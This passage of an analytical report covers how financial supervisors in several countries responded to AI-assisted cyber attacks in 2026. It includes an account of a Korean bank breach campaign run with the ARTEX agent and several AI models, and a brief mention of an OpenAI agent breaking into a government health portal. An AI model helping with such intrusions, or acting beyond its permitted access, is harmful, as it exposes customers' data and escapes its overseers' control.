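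According to News Wire, the Reserve Bank concluded only that institutions have less time to detect threats, install patches and contain attacks. The available measurements support that conclusion. But News Wire also repeated the BIS paper's claim that the window has narrowed "from weeks to minutes", along with CrowdStrike's 89%. These are two of the paper's weaker figures, and the article presented them on the BIS's authority without mentioning the problems with either.

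The Reserve Bank reported that recent incidents in the systems that move money between banks had "remained within expected levels" and caused no supervisory concern. It is still reviewing whether those systems could withstand and recover from a serious attack, so the incident record does not show how well prepared the operators are.

A stress test that the Reserve Bank ran with the Australian regulator APRA has a similar limitation. It showed that New Zealand's four largest banks could absorb the losses and keep lending in a scenario that combined a cyber event with an oil price shock, a 6% fall in GDP and a sharp drop in property prices. But a bank could pass such a test and still need a week to restore its payment system.

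A month earlier, on 15 October, the Reserve Bank and the Financial Markets Authority had told firms what they expected on frontier AI. They named three risks: more cyber attacks, harder governance problems, and growing dependence on a few suppliers. Their main advice was to concentrate on "getting the basics right", according to LiveNews.co.nz's *RBNZ and FMA outline supervisory expectations on cyber and AI risks* (2026). Xinhua's *New Zealand regulators unveil supervisory expectations on AI-related cyber risks* (2026) also reported that the expectations build on existing obligations.

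New Zealand was not among the 11 jurisdictions in the BIS paper, so its response is slight further evidence that supervisors are taking similar approaches. *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's regulator, the DFSA, has a similar message. It covers developments up to 23 October and describes existing frameworks for cyber security, resilience and suppliers as still relevant, but sets no requirements.

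But New Zealand also shows a weakness in relying on existing rules, because some of them are not in force yet. Its Operational Resilience Standard, which takes effect in 2028, will require banks and similar firms to identify their critical operations, decide how much disruption they could accept, and get better at recovering. The Basel Committee recommended nearly the same steps in March 2021. Until the standard takes effect, the Reserve Bank will have to use its other requirements to push banks toward these steps.

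### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

AI-assisted attacks on banks are now well documented. The best evidence comes from CrowdStrike, which announced on 7 October that it had found the infrastructure behind a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. The attacker stole data from them, according to CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The company's investigators traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the AI sessions, so they could see what the attacker had asked the AI to do instead of guessing from the speed or style of the attacks.

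The main tool was ARTEX, an AI agent for testing network security. A Chinese security engineer had published it as open-source software earlier in the year, with a notice against using it on real online systems. ARTEX needs to connect to a separate AI model. According to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), CrowdStrike found that the attacker had mainly connected ARTEX to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a company that resells access to models.

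Many reports also named Anthropic's Claude Code, which can mislead because Claude Code is a program that can run on other companies' models. In some of these sessions, the attacker ran it on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. The attacker may also have used Anthropic's own models. In Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, CrowdStrike describes the attacker asking Claude where criminals usually sell Korean data.

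CrowdStrike believes, with only moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It also found personal details that it thought were probably the attacker's, but it could not confirm the connection (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). Lim Jong-in, who chairs Soongsil University's AI committee, warned against drawing conclusions about who was responsible (Lee, 2026, *Fines won't fix problem*).

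The attacker seemed to have little skill. When asked what the AI had made possible, Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated the case, replied, "All of it." The tools found and exploited weaknesses in websites, which used to take specialist knowledge. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meyers put equal weight on the victims' poor security, without which the attacks would have failed. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and benefits when banks worry about AI. That makes its emphasis on basic mistakes more credible, since banks can fix many of them without buying an AI product.

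At several institutions the attacker got in through supporting systems used by employees or loan brokers, not through the core banking platform. Meyers suggested that some banks had tested the core platform but neglected their other systems. A bank that applies the older resilience guidance by ranking its systems according to their importance to critical operations risks giving low priority to a loan brokers' website, even though it may hold thousands of customers' personal details.

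#### How many firms and how much damage

By 14 October, South Korea's Financial Services Commission had counted 16 firms hit by suspected AI-agent attacks, up from an initial seven, and about 100,000 exposed records. The records included names, contact details and national registration numbers, but regulators had found no evidence that the attackers got account or card numbers (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

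The count then rose to 40 incidents at 37 firms, with more than 473,000 exposed records, for the five weeks from 30 September to 3 November. The thieves took at least 1 billion won, or about $737,000, which Park (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, wrongly converts to $737 million. The later figures cover security incidents in general, and some of these may not have involved AI. Officials described even the 16 earlier cases only as "suspected" AI attacks, and regulators were still investigating whether a single group was behind them.

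KB Kookmin Bank first reported that the breach affected 119 customers. By November the number was 2,210, according to Lee (2026), in *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree*. Hana Bank had 89 affected customers and Shinhan about 25,000. These three large banks account for roughly 27,000 people, so most of the 100,000 records in the October count probably came from other firms, which included savings banks, online lenders and cryptocurrency businesses.

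The damage to the financial system as a whole was minor. Direct theft averaged about $18,000 per incident, and the regulators' accounts describe no bank run or payment system failure. However, stolen personal data can lead to fraud for years, and on 6 October the authorities issued a consumer alert and began a month of special measures against fraud (Jun 2026, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*).

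In Korea, one person with cheap tools seems to have gone from firm to firm, finding separate weaknesses at each. Crisanto and colleagues had most feared a different kind of spread, in which a flaw at one shared supplier harms many banks. Meyers considered the Korean case significant because AI had let one human attack many targets in a very short time. Mapping shared suppliers would do little against such attacks. Banks might do more by warning each other quickly, because the second bank could learn from what happened to the first.

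#### Ignored instructions and unspent budgets

Korean regulators were checking firms' basic security when the attacks came to light. They inspected 555 financial firms in 12 areas and found deficiencies at 130 (23.4%). Common problems were missing patches, poor oversight of systems that the manufacturer no longer supported, a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, and weak checks on who could use external systems. The regulators did not publish results for each firm, so it is unclear how many of the breached firms were among the 130.

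These are all established practices, which fits the BIS paper's view that firms mainly need to do what supervisors already ask. But Korean supervisors had repeatedly called for inspections and stronger controls, including after a massive breach at Lotte Card in 2025, and Shin Jin-chang, the commission's secretary general, found it "deeply troubling" that firms still had such gaps. A letter telling banks to apply the same rules faster may achieve little if they ignored the earlier calls.

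The commission now wants to make chief executives and boards more accountable. Lim doubted that fines and stricter rules would be enough, because companies cannot manage some of these threats alone. He proposed a task force run from the president's office and a national security platform that would use AI to assess users' behaviour.

Korean banks plan to spend more in response. Shinhan intends to raise its information security budget from 40.6 billion won to 115 billion (about $85 million) in 2027, and KB Kookmin is considering more than 100 billion. Yet the banks with the four largest budgets in Lee's comparison expected to spend only 60% to 87% of them in 2026. KB Kookmin, for example, expected to spend 52 billion of its 86.1 billion won. Lee also reports concerns about a shortage of specialist staff and about how much authority security officers have. If these problems caused the underspending,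 larger budgets alone will not help much.

### The wider rise in attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access, as the Korean attacker had done. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

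This is the strongest support so far for the BIS paper's main recommendation, because it comes from an agency that sees attacks across a whole country. An important limit is that the attackers it describes mostly used cheap or open models, not the strongest ones. Good practice might stop nearly all of their attacks and still fail more often against someone with unrestricted use of a model like Mythos 5.

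Japan's figures rose even more sharply. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the spring's daily rate. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI, but the figures cover every industry and do not show which tools the attackers used.

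On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The United States counts financial services as critical infrastructure. A warning about targets does not show how many attacks succeeded.

In Britain, the FCA also received more reports of cyber incidents from financial firms in October than in any other month of the previous year and a half (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*). The count covers all cyber incidents, whether or not they involved AI. But Korea, Japan and Britain all recorded unusually high numbers that month, and the British security agency dates the rise in AI-assisted attacks to just before it. A change in one country's reporting habits could not explain all of this.

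In September Australia disclosed another accident with an AI agent. An OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal in June, a month before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Such cases create a problem for banks that rely on cyber insurance. According to Claims Journal, insurers are now asking whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under their policies, and who is liable for the losses it causes. British authorities had advised firms in May to review their cyber insurance.

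### Newer models compared with those tested in the spring

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, earlier versions of two of the models the Korean attacker used. Neither could finish the attack on a simulated company network, though the newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six of ten attempts in the spring.

By October, GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek "flash" model (a label AI companies usually give to their cheaper, faster versions) were helping someone with little skill break into real financial firms. This does not show that the two models had caught up with Mythos Preview. A person directed the Korean attacks, and nobody has published how many attempts failed, whereas AISI gave the models it tested no human help and counted their failures. The models AISI tested also started inside the network, while the Korean attacker had to get in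 from outside but may have found customers' data on the first system they entered.

The comparison shows that an attacker can do a lot without a frontier model. In Korea, weaker models with a human operator were enough to attack the neglected parts of large banks. Restricting access to Mythos, as Anthropic and then the US government did, could not have prevented these attacks.

Officials expect open models to keep improving. In August UK Finance, citing AISI's evidence, said that open models may lag the frontier by only four to eight months. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI agents and open-weight models had become notably more sophisticated since July. The report's summary gives no test scores to compare with AISI's spring results, so it does not show whether the lag has grown or shrunk.

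### What supervisors have done

Some of the new measures concern how banks defend themselves against attackers who use AI, and others concern the AI that banks use in their own business. The second kind has little bearing on the BIS paper's main argument, because a bank could control its own chatbots and trading models perfectly and still lose data to someone using a model it has never heard of.

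| Date (2026) | Measure | Subject | Effect on the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September | UK: FCA review of firms' experience | Defence | None |
| 29 September | US: remarks by Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve | Defence | None |
| October | UK: FCA examples of good and poor practice | Banks' own AI | Helps firms apply existing rules |
| 15 October | New Zealand: expectations on frontier AI | Mainly defence | Builds on existing duties |
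| 4 November | US: examination framework from the Comptroller of the Currency | Banks' own AI | Adds AI questions to existing examinations |
| 5 November | South Korea: plan to replace network separation | Both | Would change a binding rule |
| 19 November | UK: draft guidance on cyber risk | Defence | Explains existing rules |
| November | UK: effective practices on AI and cyber risk | Defence | None |

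#### Britain

The FCA published its review a week before the BIS paper, which drew on it. The FCA had asked firms how frontier AI was affecting their cyber security, and the review reported their observations without adding rules, guidance or expectations, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The firms' observations are not measurements, but they describe the practical problems in more detail than the BIS paper does.

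The review found that firms got the most from AI when they gave it information about how their systems supported important services, limited what it could do, and had experts check the results. The FCA calls these measures a harness. Without a harness, a model may report hundreds of plausible flaws that no attacker could use, and the bank's engineers then have to sort through them.

Another theme is the work that follows when a model finds a real flaw. If a bank can test 20 patches a week, a scanner that finds 200 flaws a week will just add to the backlog. The FCA therefore suggests that firms identify the slowest stage of the work, from confirming a flaw to installing the patch, and ask their main suppliers how they are preparing for more patches.

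Firms also shared the European Systemic Risk Board's concern that ranking flaws by severity works less well when a model can combine several minor ones. The FCA proposes that firms also consider whether attackers can reach the flaw, whether it can be combined with others, what other protections exist and which services would be affected. This is sensible, but it slows each decision when the authorities want faster ones. A bank would probably have to automate part of the assessment.

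In July, the Bank of England set up a forum for sharing this kind of experience. The participants are the most important banks and market infrastructures in groups with headquarters in Britain, along with the FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre. They discuss how to use frontier AI for defence, and the Bank publishes articles on the main themes for security specialists elsewhere. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) page adds that the articles create no new expectations and that some of their content will soon be out of date. Smaller banks and British branches of foreign banks do not take part, so they depend on these articles. This is a real gap, because attackers in Korea hit many small firms.

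In November the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) jointly published draft guidance on managing cyber risk, which Shepherd reported on 19 November. It is mainly for banks, building societies and insurers that both the FCA and the PRA regulate, though the authorities also advised payment firms, electronic money firms and investment exchanges to follow it. Katharine Braddick, the head of the PRA, wanted confidence that firms have strong controls and can "detect, contain and recover quickly" from incidents.

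The draft is not binding and is still open to consultation. It is meant to clarify how existing requirements apply to cyber security. Those requirements are binding, so a bank that disregards the final guidance may find it harder to convince a supervisor that it is meeting them. The authorities put their advice on AI in a separate, non-binding document of effective practices, which is outside the consultation, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

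This appears to be the consultation that the Bank promised in July. At that time, Britain could still have adopted new rules, which would have weakened the BIS paper's claim that authorities are converging on existing ones. The British authorities instead chose to explain the existing rules and keep AI in an optional supplement, so the paper's description remains accurate for Britain.

They did so even though they now saw the danger as greater. In its November stability report, the Bank concluded that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly" and that AI was making them a more prominent threat to financial stability. It was also concerned that recent incidents had shown how difficult AI agents are to control, alone or in groups.

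#### Behind the scenes in Europe and the United States

On 13 October Reuters reported that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were privately pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the central banks feared that AI could cause serious disruption sooner than they had thought. The report, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), relied on six unnamed sources. One executive at a large European bank expressed a personal fear, rather than a forecast, of major damage within six months.

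According to the same sources, some jurisdictions may issue more formal guidance. Recovery plans are central to the older rules, so the European demands closely fit the BIS paper's advice. The demands also suggest that supervisors have become less confident that banks can keep attackers out.

In the United States, Bowman continued to favour flexibility. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that on 29 September she called on boards and managers to take an active part in preventing cyber incidents, but wanted supervisors to adjust their oversight to each bank's size and complexity. This is very close to the BIS paper's position on both boards and proportionality, but she had argued much the same in the spring, so it is hard to attribute her position to the paper.

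### Rules for banks' own AI

American regulators have been more specific about banks' own use of AI. Anand and colleagues reported that the Federal Reserve and two other leading regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence, and whether they could control systems that act increasingly on their own.

On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for such questions. Its bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the Trump administration's new name for AI. The framework covers ordinary business uses of AI such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It has 16 parts, including ones on human oversight, outside suppliers, testing and cyber security.

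The OCC's main principle is that controls should depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank should therefore ask what an AI system is allowed to do, how much control people have given it, and who is monitoring it.

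The framework covers AI specifically but does not create separate AI rules. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks need not set a separate limit on AI risk. They should manage it as part of the operational, credit and legal risks they already deal with. Crisanto and colleagues take a similar approach to AI agents but are firmer about what banks should have in place, such as an inventory of agents and a reliable way to stop them.

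The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, also belongs in this group. It gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the FCA's supervision and from tests of AI products that firms ran with its help. The law firm Latham & Watkins described it as a way to help firms apply the existing framework, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

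The two subjects overlap when a bank uses AI for defence, because an agent that looks for flaws needs access to the bank's systems. American examiners may therefore want strict limits on the same tools that other supervisors are encouraging banks to use more.

### South Korea's plan to replace a binding rule

Since 2013, after an attack disabled the computers of several banks and broadcasters, South Korea has required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. This makes it harder for intruders to reach critical systems, but it also keeps out cloud services and the most capable AI models. Financial firms complain that they cannot detect and counter AI-assisted attacks without these tools.

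In June the authorities granted temporary exemptions for AI security tools. On 5 November the chairman of the Financial Services Commission, Lee Eog-weon, went much further and announced a plan to replace the separation rules with a security framework based on AI. A task force is to produce the plan by the end of March 2027. The rules will change in stages, starting with the firms best at managing cyber risk.

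Korean authorities have decided that one of their existing rules is an obstacle to faster defence, which is the clearest departure so far from the pattern in the BIS paper. This single case is weak evidence of a wider change, because South Korea was not among the paper's 11 jurisdictions and most other countries may have no comparable rule to remove. But the European Systemic Risk Board had also listed regulation among the things that slow defenders.

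The plan could make Korean banks less safe for a time. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, pointed out that separation has helped stop intruders from spreading into critical systems, and that every new outside connection gives hackers another opportunity. The autumn attacks are consistent with this. At several firms the attacker reached supporting systems but not the core banking platform, though nobody has shown that separation was the reason. Hwang would keep systems separated to different degrees, depending on how important they and their data are. He would also let each firm connect when its controls are good enough, instead of setting one date for everyone.
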